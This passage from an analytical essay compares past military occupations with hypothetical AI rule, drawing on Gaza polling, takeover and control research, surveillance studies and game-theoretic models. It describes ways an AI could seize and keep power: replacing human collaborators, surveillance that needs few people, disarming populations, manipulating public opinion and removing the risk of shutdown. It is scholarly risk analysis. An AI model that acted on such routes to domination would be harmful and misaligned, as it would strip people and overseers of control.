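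Gaza urgently needs help, but this has not led many Palestinians to trust the Board of Peace or the committee. In August 2026, the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research's *Public Opinion Poll No (97)* (2026) found that only 24 percent trusted the board and 32 percent the committee. These figures combine Gaza and the West Bank, where opinions can differ widely. In October 2025, for example, 55 percent of Gazans opposed disarming Hamas, compared with 78 percent of people in the West Bank, according to the Australia/Israel Review, published by a pro-Israel advocacy group. People may also struggle to see the newcomers as helpers before rebuilding starts. Naharnet's *Trump meets 'Board of Peace' on Gaza plan* (2026) reports that Israel says rebuilding will not start until Hamas disarms.

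There is no sign that Palestinians share an external threat with Israel and the United States. Both countries fear Iran more than any other outside power, and both attacked it in 2026. In the August poll, 45 percent of Palestinians said they had sided with Iran in its war with the United States, and 12 percent said they had sided against Iran.

The plan's promise to leave is a form of contingent withdrawal, which Edelstein recommends. But the condition for a full withdrawal is much harder to verify than France's indemnity payments after 1815, because Israel may keep troops along Gaza's perimeter until the territory is "properly secure from any resurgent terror threat". Israeli forces have also advanced instead of withdrawing. The ceasefire deal left them in about 53 percent of Gaza, and by July 2026 they held between 67 and 70 percent, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel now controls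 up to 70% of the Gaza Strip*. Israel says they advanced because Hamas had refused to disarm.

Neither side trusts the other to keep its commitments. In the August poll, 72 percent of Palestinians opposed disarming Hamas before a full Israeli withdrawal, and the same share expected disarmament to bring more war. Israel will not withdraw first either. Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's envoy for Gaza, told the Security Council on 30 November that Israel had only partly met its commitments and that Hamas had not yet acted on its commitments. He said neither could treat the other's delay "as a license for its own inaction" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Israel has only partly met Gaza commitments*).

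## Whether people could come to accept AI rule

Under AI rule, AI systems rather than people would hold final control over a human population. This has never happened. In every occupation so far, including Gaza, both the rulers and the ruled have been human, so the history of occupation can inform guesses about AI rule only by analogy. The nearest thing to direct evidence is surveys of how much people trust today's AI systems.

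### Three ways AI could come to govern

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three ways people could be disempowered if AI systems seized control for themselves. The systems might hold illegitimate power over people (domination), people might lose the ability to build decent daily lives (incapacitation), or humanity might lose its say in where civilisation goes (disenfranchisement). Occupied populations have often suffered domination while most people still worked, married and brought up children, so one kind of disempowerment need not bring the others.

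An AI takeover would resemble an occupation because it would probably begin with force or the threat of it, and the ruler would be an outsider. But if the AI system meant to keep control, its rule would be closer to annexation, and Korea under Japan or the Baltic states under the Soviet Union would be better comparisons than Japan under MacArthur. This weakens the analogy, because Edelstein's conditions apply to occupiers that plan to leave.

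A group of people might instead rule by means of AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, point out that this danger grows as AI becomes more obedient, since nobody can use a system to seize power unless it does what they want. Because people would still hold final control, this would not be AI rule in the strict sense unless the group lost control of its systems. If the group were a foreign government that planned to leave, this would be an ordinary occupation that used AI, and the evidence from past occupations would apply fairly directly.

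Control might also pass to AI gradually, with people's agreement. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes how this could happen even if an AI system began with a narrow legal mandate. Legislators who saw it doing well might vote to give it more tasks. In a crisis it might exceed its powers, and legislators might approve this afterwards because the intervention worked. The boundaries between tasks are also vague, so a system that coordinates transport could soon be making decisions about energy and housing.

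Some people would choose AI rule. One contributor to a discussion in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought favours building "smart, reflective, virtuous AIs" and then handing control to them. Governments have so far delegated much less to AI. In 2025 Albania appointed a chatbot called Diella as a minister, according to Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025).

Gradually delegating government to AI hardly resembles a military occupation. It is more like medieval Genoa hiring an outsider to govern for a year, although the Genoese could end their arrangement more easily, by letting the contract lapse.

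### Enemies that people and an AI ruler might share

A shared threat would help an AI ruler only if people feared it more than they feared the AI. The threat might be a rival state, a rival AI or a disaster.

Fear of a rival state could persuade people to delegate power to AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a belief in the United States that the country is racing China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A public that feared losing might let AI systems run more of its defence, much as Yoshida tolerated American troops. The fear may be exaggerated, since Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear committed to such a race. They also warn that racing makes AI more likely to escape human control and rule people itself. If an AI system ruled every country, there would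 be no rival state to fear, and people would then lose this reason for accepting its rule.

A rival AI could remain dangerous for longer. If several powerful systems controlled different territories, people might accept one as protection against another. Bales suggests people might form alliances with some systems against others. But they would need to know which system was more dangerous, and they might depend on their own ruler for that information. An AI ruler would have the same reason as a human occupier to exaggerate threats.

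A pandemic or financial collapse would be a weaker basis for lasting rule. It could make people want help, which is closer to Edelstein's condition of need, but the reason for emergency powers fades when the emergency ends.

Western Germans could compare the American and Soviet armies for themselves. People would have much less evidence for judging an AI system's intentions, and if it had just seized power by force, they would have good reason to fear it. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that the share of people who say AI products make them nervous has risen to 52 percent, although being nervous about a product is very different from fearing a ruler.

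### Whether an AI could promise to leave

An AI system would have no home country to return to, so withdrawal would have to mean giving up control while the computers stayed in place. The table lists what gave people reason to expect human occupiers to leave. The last column, on whether an AI ruler would have anything similar, is reasoning by analogy.

| Reason to expect departure | Example | Equivalent for an AI ruler |
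|---|---|---|
| Staying was costly | Soviet Union in eastern Europe, 1989 | Weak, if machines could keep order cheaply |
| Politics at home favoured leaving | United States in Cuba, 1902 | None, unless people still controlled the AI |
| Partners would object to a longer stay | Allies in France, 1815–18 | Perhaps rival AI systems, if they did not collude |
| The occupier handed power back in stages | Allies in Italy, from 1943 | Possible, but it might be able to take everything back |

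A staged handover looks the most promising because it needs neither voters nor an army. But a transfer of power is convincing only if it is hard to reverse. A city council that an AI ruler could overrule within the hour would have no more independence than the partisan-held areas that the German army could retake at will.

Rost compares AI authority with the Roman dictatorship, an emergency office limited to six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because a dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, belonged to a society that expected him to step down, and faced consequences if he didn't. An AI ruler might not meet any of these conditions. Rost leaves open the possibility that it would still accept human correction as the best way to keep people's trust, but people would then depend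 on its continuing to want that trust.

An AI ruler might also lose interest in ruling. Bales argues that AI systems have most reason to control people while they still need human labour or fear human resistance. Much stronger systems might neither need people nor fear them, and so might leave them alone. This is the closest equivalent to an occupier going home when staying is no longer worth it. But nobody could rely on this happening, and Bales adds that such systems might still change the world in dangerous ways.

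A promise would mean most if people delegated power gradually, because they could decide how to take it back before they gave it up. Rost considers an AI authority that would need regular reauthorisation and that human institutions could suspend or dissolve. But people could keep the legal right to do this after losing the practical ability. After twenty years, few might remember how to do the work the AI had taken over, and dismissing it could cause blackouts.

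### Inspecting the promise

An AI's promise could in principle be more believable than a human's. Egyptians could not inspect Gladstone's thoughts, but engineers can examine an AI system's internal workings and test it thousands of times. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments to one another. If so, an AI ruler might also be able to bind itself to its promises.

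Rost distinguishes two obstacles to understanding an AI system's decisions. People may lack the tools to see how the system reaches them, which is an engineering problem they may solve. Or people may see every step but be unable to follow the reasoning because it is beyond any human mind. Current methods can identify individual features inside large models but do not explain the models' decisions.

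Inspectors might be able to check one promise without following all of a ruler's reasoning, just as a bank's auditors can check that the money is there without understanding every loan. It is unclear whether a disposition to give up power can be checked separately from the rest of an AI's reasoning. Inspection would also have to be independent, and an AI that controlled the laboratories could control what the inspectors saw, so inspection would be far more useful before a handover than after a takeover.

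Even a successful inspection would show only what the system intended at the time. Gladstone was probably sincere about leaving Egypt, but later British governments found reasons to stay, and a later version of an AI system might also find reasons to keep ruling.

### Payment in advance

People would not need to trust an AI's promises if it paid them first. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) uses simple games to study when an AI that is indifferent to human welfare would still choose not to take everything. The AI in these games wants something people produce, such as zinc, and no government can punish it.

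Suppose the system has only one chance to take the zinc. It would take all of any large surplus, so people who expect this produce only enough to live on, leaving almost nothing to steal. The system can ignore them and do something else, or pay them now for zinc they will make later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ignoring them is worth 30 to the system, and the zinc, after subtracting the price, is worth 50 when it arrives. Paying in advance is better if the system values a later gain at more than 60 percent of an immediate one, since 0.6 × 50 = 30. Thompson adapted this game from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits and traders in precolonial west central Africa.

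The result is less comforting for people under permanent AI rule. In Thompson's game with a single ruler that nobody can escape, the system never pays, because it can tax. Suppose it could either take 40 units every year or seize 100 this year and get only 10 in each later year, because discouraged people would produce less. Taxing is better for the system if it values a gain next year at least two thirds as much as the same gain this year. Thompson expects a system with no natural lifespan to be that patient, and thinks it might limit its own powers, for example by fixing the tax rate, so that people would produce more.

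This ruler resembles Germany during its occupation of France, when it took a large share of French output but left the factories running. Thompson concedes that the same logic could describe an owner who keeps slaves healthy because they work better. People might go along with such an arrangement, but under the model they have little reason to accept it.

If several AI systems competed for people's output and people could move between them, a system that took too much would lose its workers. People would do better than under a single ruler, though Thompson still expects each system to take something without paying.

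The outcomes of all these games follow from payoffs that Thompson chose, and two of the assumptions matter a great deal. In the game with advance payment, the system cannot take the payment back once it has the zinc. In every version, it also wants what people make. Thompson argues that it might buy human work even if it could do everything better itself, because its own time would be worth more elsewhere. Bales thinks a sufficiently advanced system would have little to gain from human labour. Both could be right, since human work might be worth something to an AI system but too little for people to live on.

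### Trust in chatbots and the standard of good rule

A ruler can meet Hechter's standard of effective and fair rule without leaving. An AI system that expects to stay may even have an advantage in meeting it, though such a system could not also reassure people by promising to withdraw.

Recent surveys give some idea of whether people think AI could meet the standard. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which draws on seven rounds of questions to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, found that 55 percent trusted AI chatbots and about 34 percent trusted the companies that make them. People trusted chatbots more than civil servants but less than family doctors.

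The index is also probably wrong to report that 58 percent trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. Project Liberty reports the same research as two separate answers, with 58 percent trusting their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 percent trusting elected officials to do so. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* also describes a 30-point gap, which fits Project Liberty's version.

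A smaller share, 38 percent, would trust AI over officials to make decisions for them, according to Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support*. The same group's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* found that agreement rose slightly in each round between March and August 2025. People can think AI would decide better without wanting it to have the final say. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing more than other people does not give anyone the right to rule them.

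The clearest evidence on effectiveness and fairness comes from a survey in the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), which asked people how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes.

| Outcome | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Services better suited to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep the final say in critical areas | 37% |
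| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

People are more likely to believe that AI will make government effective than that it will make it fair, and 35 percent of respondents were not confident of any of the six outcomes. Some of this doubt may be about government agencies rather than AI, since people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic. Chatbots may still seem more impartial than politicians, as the Americans did to many Germans during denazification.

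These answers poorly predict how people would feel about an AI ruler. A chatbot can't arrest anyone, and people can stop using it if it gives bad advice. Trust can also collapse once an outsider starts governing, as it did in Iraq. Nobody knows whether a nonhuman ruler would face a larger or smaller penalty than the alien rulers in the experiment by Horne and colleagues.

People under AI rule might also find it hard to tell whether the ruler was effective and fair. They might not be able to follow its reasons, but they could judge it by its record, as legislators judge a central bank by inflation. Rost doubts that this would work with a far more capable ruler, because it could influence the measures used to judge it, and people would struggle to work out how things would have gone without it. Rost assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job, so the argument doesn't depend on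 bad intentions.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that people in control of advanced AI could manipulate a population into accepting them willingly. An AI ruler might do the same. In the Global Dialogues surveys, 44.5 percent of people said they felt more certain of their beliefs after talking to an AI system, and 4.8 percent said they felt less certain. This shows some influence over people's confidence, but not that an AI system can make people believe anything. Pollsters in West Berlin could test whether Germans were flattering the occupier by sending some interviewers under a German name. That test would not reveal whether an AI ruler had shaped the opinions themselves.

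### Whether people should accept a benevolent master

Even if people accepted an AI ruler, they might be wrong to do so. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would leave us unfree. Luck (2024) sets out this argument and disputes it in *Freedom, AI and God*.

Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that freedom means not being subject to anyone's uncontrolled power. On this view, a horse whose rider lets it wander is not free, because the rider can pull the reins at any time. A superintelligence could likewise interfere in our choices whenever it wanted to. Citizens can check a government because they can ultimately overthrow it, but we could not overthrow a superintelligence. We would therefore be unfree even if it consulted us and never interfered against our wishes.

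Luck replies that the same reasoning would give us reason to hope that God does not exist, since God would have even more power over us. Many people who value freedom would not accept that conclusion. Luck then imagines a future in which humans grow decadent and decide to attack other civilisations, and argues that a friendly AI that could stop the attacks would be better than one that could never act against human interests. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while someone is still able to stop us for the right reasons, as parents can stop their children.

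In their published reply, *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call this approach highly problematic if we understand how the system works, and more so if we don't.

Luck's example shows that uncontrolled power over people can have good results. But it assumes that the AI has the right reasons, and people living under an AI would most want to know whether it did. Those who want God to exist usually take God to be good by definition, but a machine is not good by definition. The comparison with parents also has an unhappy history, since Baring used a similar one to justify British rule in Egypt. Luck acknowledges that adults are not children, and is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

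Part of the disagreement is about whether power counts as domination when it isn't used. Bales takes no side and studies cases where AI systems do exercise illegitimate power. He also notes that a basketball coach has a good deal of power over the players without dominating them, because they consent and the coach works for their benefit. The players can leave the team, though. An AI ruler that people could dismiss would be much easier to defend than one that was merely kind, and it would no longer hold final control.

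### What plenty could buy

An AI ruler might be able to offer far more wealth than any human occupier. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Scarcity might then largely disappear as a source of conflict. Sceptics reply that people would still have to build and distribute new inventions, which takes time.

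If past occupations are a guide, such wealth would do more for an AI ruler that was already secure than for one facing serious resistance. It might also take years to win people over, as economic growth did in West Germany.

People may also accept the benefits and still want the ruler gone, as some Iraqis wanted the foreign troops gone even though they felt safer with them there. If prosperity works the same way, it could keep people quiet without winning their consent. It might do more under gradual delegation, because people who had chosen the system could see prosperity as proof that they had chosen well.

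Much would depend on where the wealth came from. West Germans and Japanese earned most of their prosperity by working in their own factories, and the United States wanted those factories on its side. In the Global Dialogues surveys, 55 percent of respondents expected AI to make good jobs harder to find. If AI systems did nearly all the work, people could be rich and still have nothing to bargain with, because the ruler could cut off their income without losing anything it needed.

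## Whether AI rule could last without acceptance

Most human occupiers needed help from the people they ruled, even when those people wanted them gone. Germany could take more than a third of French output in 1941 and 1942 because French clerks, police and railway workers kept doing their jobs. Unpopular occupiers relied on local helpers and on force, so they needed a great many people. Whether an unpopular AI ruler could last depends largely on how soon it could do the helpers' work and use force without people.

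### What an AI ruler could ask for and offer

An AI system runs on computers that need electricity, cooling, spare parts and new chips, and people run the industries that supply them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect robots to do an AI's physical work eventually, but they think that until then it would probably act through people or remote-controlled machines such as drones. An AI that took power before capable robots were common would therefore need engineers, miners and lorry drivers, and probably some officials whom others were used to obeying.

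Like colonial rulers, an AI ruler could offer its collaborators salaries, trade and help against local rivals. If it meant to stay, it could also spare them the fear of being left behind among resentful neighbours.

But people who worked for the AI would have a different fear, of becoming useless. If a robot will replace an engineer in five years, the engineer has little reason to believe a ten-year promise, and may even be helping to build the robot. The AI could pay wages in advance, but its workers would still have to trust it to protect them from angry neighbours later.

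Helpers who foresaw this might refuse to work, but they would have to refuse together, because a ruler needs only some of them. When García Calderón would not cede territory, Chile turned to Iglesias instead, and when Cho Man-sik would not sign, the Soviet Union promoted Kim Il Sung. An AI ruler could consider far more candidates and might know more about each. In Marcum's account, politicians can bargain partly because the occupier doesn't know how strongly they object to its demands. They would find it harder to bluff a ruler that read their private messages.

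### How helpers lose their bargaining power

Helpers can lose their bargaining power long before they lose their jobs. Suppose a strike by railway staff would cost an occupier 40 a month, in invented units, and bringing in its own staff would cost 30. The strikers could win concessions worth up to 30. If machines could run the railway for 2, the staff could win no more than 2, even while they still drove every train.

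Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole states in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments have served people tolerably well largely because they needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools. It also can't treat its soldiers, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, because the soldiers may overthrow it or let somebody else do so. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. If AI did most of this work, the government would lose these reasons for restraint, even if nobody planned it.

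The closest existing example of rule without acceptance may be the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Such governments tend to depend less on their citizens, and can use the money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. A state that lived on AI profits might depend on its citizens even less, because it would need fewer loyal people.

A coup normally needs the support of many soldiers and officials. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a leader could replace these people with AI systems loyal to the leader alone. If that would work for a human leader, it would presumably also work for an AI system trying to take power for itself.

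Some of these restraints were always weaker in occupations. German soldiers in Poland did not come from Polish families, and an occupier's own voters or generals often limited it more than the inhabitants could. But occupiers still had to leave the local elite something worth keeping. Japan's ministers saved the throne partly because the Americans preferred to govern through them. If the Americans could easily have run every ministry themselves, the ministers would have had much less bargaining power.

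The argument about states depends on how far automation goes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume, explicitly or implicitly, uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled when AI could do a clerk's work but not an electrician's, clerks would lose their bargaining power and electricians might gain some.

### Cameras, police and the manpower limit

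Ruling by force also takes people. By Edelstein's figures, the occupiers of Kosovo had about 30 soldiers for every thousand inhabitants. Holding 8 billion people at that ratio would take 240 million soldiers. It would take 20 million police officers even at the ratio of police to population in Korea in 1941, which was about one to 400.

AI could reduce these numbers, because much of the work of control is watching people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance. At least one occupier, Israel, reportedly already uses facial recognition at checkpoints, according to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026).

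Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China. Simply comparing places would mislead, because local police buy more of the technology after protests, so the places with the most unrest also tend to have the most facial recognition. The researchers instead used weather, such as rain and thunder, which affects whether people in a particular place come out on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. They checked whether weather that favoured unrest led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more facial recognition.

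Increasing the stock of facial recognition by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical difference between places, cut the effect of such weather by a quarter. The cut was about half where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, but cameras without AI didn't reduce the effect. AI bought by other government departments didn't reduce it either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

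The estimate for facial recognition alone is imprecise and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance in two of its four versions. People who stay home because of the weather may also be easier to deter than people with a serious grievance. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

Their findings on staffing are more relevant to the manpower limit. A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. Facial recognition saves a human government some labour but requires people to interpret the results, and an AI ruler might not need people for that work.

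### Why surveillance still fails

China's government has a large police force and an enormous surveillance system, but people there still protest. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* cites the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent. The rise is compatible with the study of facial recognition, since there might have been even more protest without the technology.

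AI rule may still need acceptance, partly because systems for predicting trouble make mistakes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that a ruler has to choose between two kinds of mistake. If the system raises an alarm at slight evidence, the police will punish many harmless people and cause a backlash, but if it waits for strong evidence, they will miss real threats. On this account, China swings between tightening control and suddenly loosening it.

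A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the problem can be. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 10 million are planning an uprising.

| Setting | Plotters caught | Harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: flags 90% of plotters and 1% of everyone else | 900 | About 100,000 |
| Cautious: flags 40% of plotters and 0.01% of everyone else | 400 | About 1,000 |

At the sensitive setting, more than 99 percent of the people flagged are innocent. Arresting everyone flagged would be close to the indiscriminate violence that Kalyvas argues drives people into the resistance. At the cautious setting, 600 plotters remain free. A better system would reduce both kinds of error, and a ruler with cheap machines could investigate people before punishing them.

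Repression can also make the AI system worse. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* (Yang) calls this the "authoritarian data problem", in which people who fear punishment hide what they think, leaving less useful information for training AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese users censor themselves or switch to puns and coded phrases, so censorship algorithms get fewer examples of the posts they are supposed to catch. A government might make up for this with posts from freer countries. An AI that ruled everyone would not have that option, but it would still have whatever people wrote before it took power. It might also learn more from what people did than from what they said.

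All this evidence concerns surveillance, but rulers also need a way to arrest people. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make military units more autonomous and to help states shut down unrest before it has much effect. If machines could do this without human crews, rulers would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse to fire. Nobody has tried to suppress a large population mainly with such machines, so we don't know how well they would work against people determined to sabotage them.

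### Whether needing people would make an AI treat them well

An AI ruler that depended on people might have a reason to look after them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, built a mathematical model to examine this idea. In the model, many copies of an AI system share the same software and equipment, so one failure can affect them all. The copies then need repair, which people or the AI itself can provide. Helping people uses some of a copy's resources, but people are more likely to repair the copies that have helped them.

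The model does not assume that the AI plans ahead. It works like natural selection, in which the behaviour that makes a line of AI systems grow fastest in the long run becomes the most common. In the simplest case, people always identify the helpful copies correctly and give no reward except repair. The share of AI behaviour that helps people is then

share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × *h*,

where *p* is the chance of a failure in each cycle of training and use, *c* is the fraction of its resources that an AI gives up by helping, and *h* is the AI's capacity to repair itself as a fraction of people's capacity to repair it. If the formula gives a negative number, the share is zero.

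With a 2 percent chance of failure and a 10 percent penalty for helping, the share of helpful copies is 20 percent when the AI can't repair itself at all. It falls to about 10 percent when the AI has a tenth of people's repair capacity, and to zero when it has about a fifth, so helpful behaviour disappears while people are still much better at repairs. It also disappears if people can't reliably tell helpful copies from selfish ones. With the same numbers and an AI that can't repair itself, they have to be right more than about 86 percent of the time for helpful behaviour to last.

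Dependence can protect people even when it does not produce much help. Under the model's assumptions, an AI that relies entirely on human repair can't drive the human population to zero. Fewer people would do less repair, so each failure would shrink the AI population further and reduce the harm it did. The human population could still fall a long way, however.

An AI that can grow without human repair may have no such limit. In one example, Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures occurred. In 52 percent of the simulations, helpful behaviour became common enough within ten human generations to keep the human population growing.

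The two warn that these are theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody can measure most of the quantities involved. The model also leaves out coercion, which matters a good deal when the AI is a ruler. People in the model freely decide which AIs to repair, but an AI that controlled people's food could order engineers to repair it whether or not it had helped anyone. French railway workers similarly kept the trains running for a ruler that was exploiting them.

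Refusing such orders would also be hard to organise. In the model, judging which AI systems deserve repair takes effort, while everyone shares the benefits of better behaviour. Unless those who make the effort get something extra for it, those who don't will do better and eventually replace them. Engineers under AI rule would face a similar temptation, since each could earn a reward by continuing to work while others risked striking.

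### How long the dependence might last

People would have leverage over an AI ruler for as long as it needed industries run by humans, which could be a long time. Chip factories rely on thousands of specialised suppliers, and an AI that could design replacements for all of them would still have to build the replacements. An AI that disrupted these industries by seizing power might damage the machines it ran on.

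But the period could also be much shorter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and that rapid industrial expansion would likely follow. Progress would be slower in fields that need expensive or lengthy experiments. Even so, people might keep their bargaining power for years rather than generations. An AI that expected to become independent soon would also have a reason to wait before challenging anyone.

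Rival AI systems could extend that period. The people Germany and Japan conquered could not defeat them, but foreign enemies did, and strong rivals might do the same to an AI ruler. A rival might arm resisters or offer people better terms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and key parts of the chip supply chain among democratic countries, mainly so that no small group of people can take control. This would also make it harder for one AI system to seize everything it needed. But rivals could also divide the world between them, or fight a war that killed the people they were competing for.

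An AI ruler might face rivals within its own government. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials would not build independent power or defy orders on principle, provided somebody controls them. A ruling AI that could not fully control the systems beneath it would have to bargain with them, as human rulers do with generals. People would gain from this only if those systems had some reason to seek human support.

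The size of the human population would be another obstacle to AI rule. Billions of people live near power lines, roads and cables, and a small fraction of them could do a lot of damage. But, as in occupied Europe, joining a resistance would be dangerous, and one more recruit would make little difference. Numbers gave people power over past rulers mainly because those rulers needed many of them to keep working, so a strike would have little effect on a ruler that didn't need the strikers' work.

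### If people were no longer worth exploiting

The conquerors Liberman studied had a reason to keep most of their subjects alive, because they needed workers. Germany, for example, fed French adults, though badly. That reason lasts only while people's work is worth more to the ruler than the food, land and energy they use. An AI that could get the same work from machines with fewer resources would not have this reason to feed people.

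Kulveit and colleagues point out that even very cruel political systems relied on human labour, so they eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. An economy run by AI might instead keep growing while AI systems outbid people for land and energy and made necessities unaffordable. This could happen without any hostility towards people or any decision to starve them.

It is less clear that such an AI would choose to govern. Controlling billions of people takes effort, and the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that seeking extreme power does not generally serve an AI's goals better than seeking a moderate amount. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that an AI may find more direct ways to reach its goal than seeking power. But they reply that a sufficiently superior system would find it easy to disempower people, and would gain from removing even a small chance that people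 would shut it down or change its goals. It might also be able to seek power while pursuing its goal directly. Their reply is strongest for goals without limits, such as making as much of something as possible, because extra resources would always help.

Removing a threat does not require governing the people who pose it. An AI could take away people's weapons and their access to computers without collecting taxes or running courts. People could go on governing themselves on whatever land the AI left them, but they could not stop it from taking that land later.
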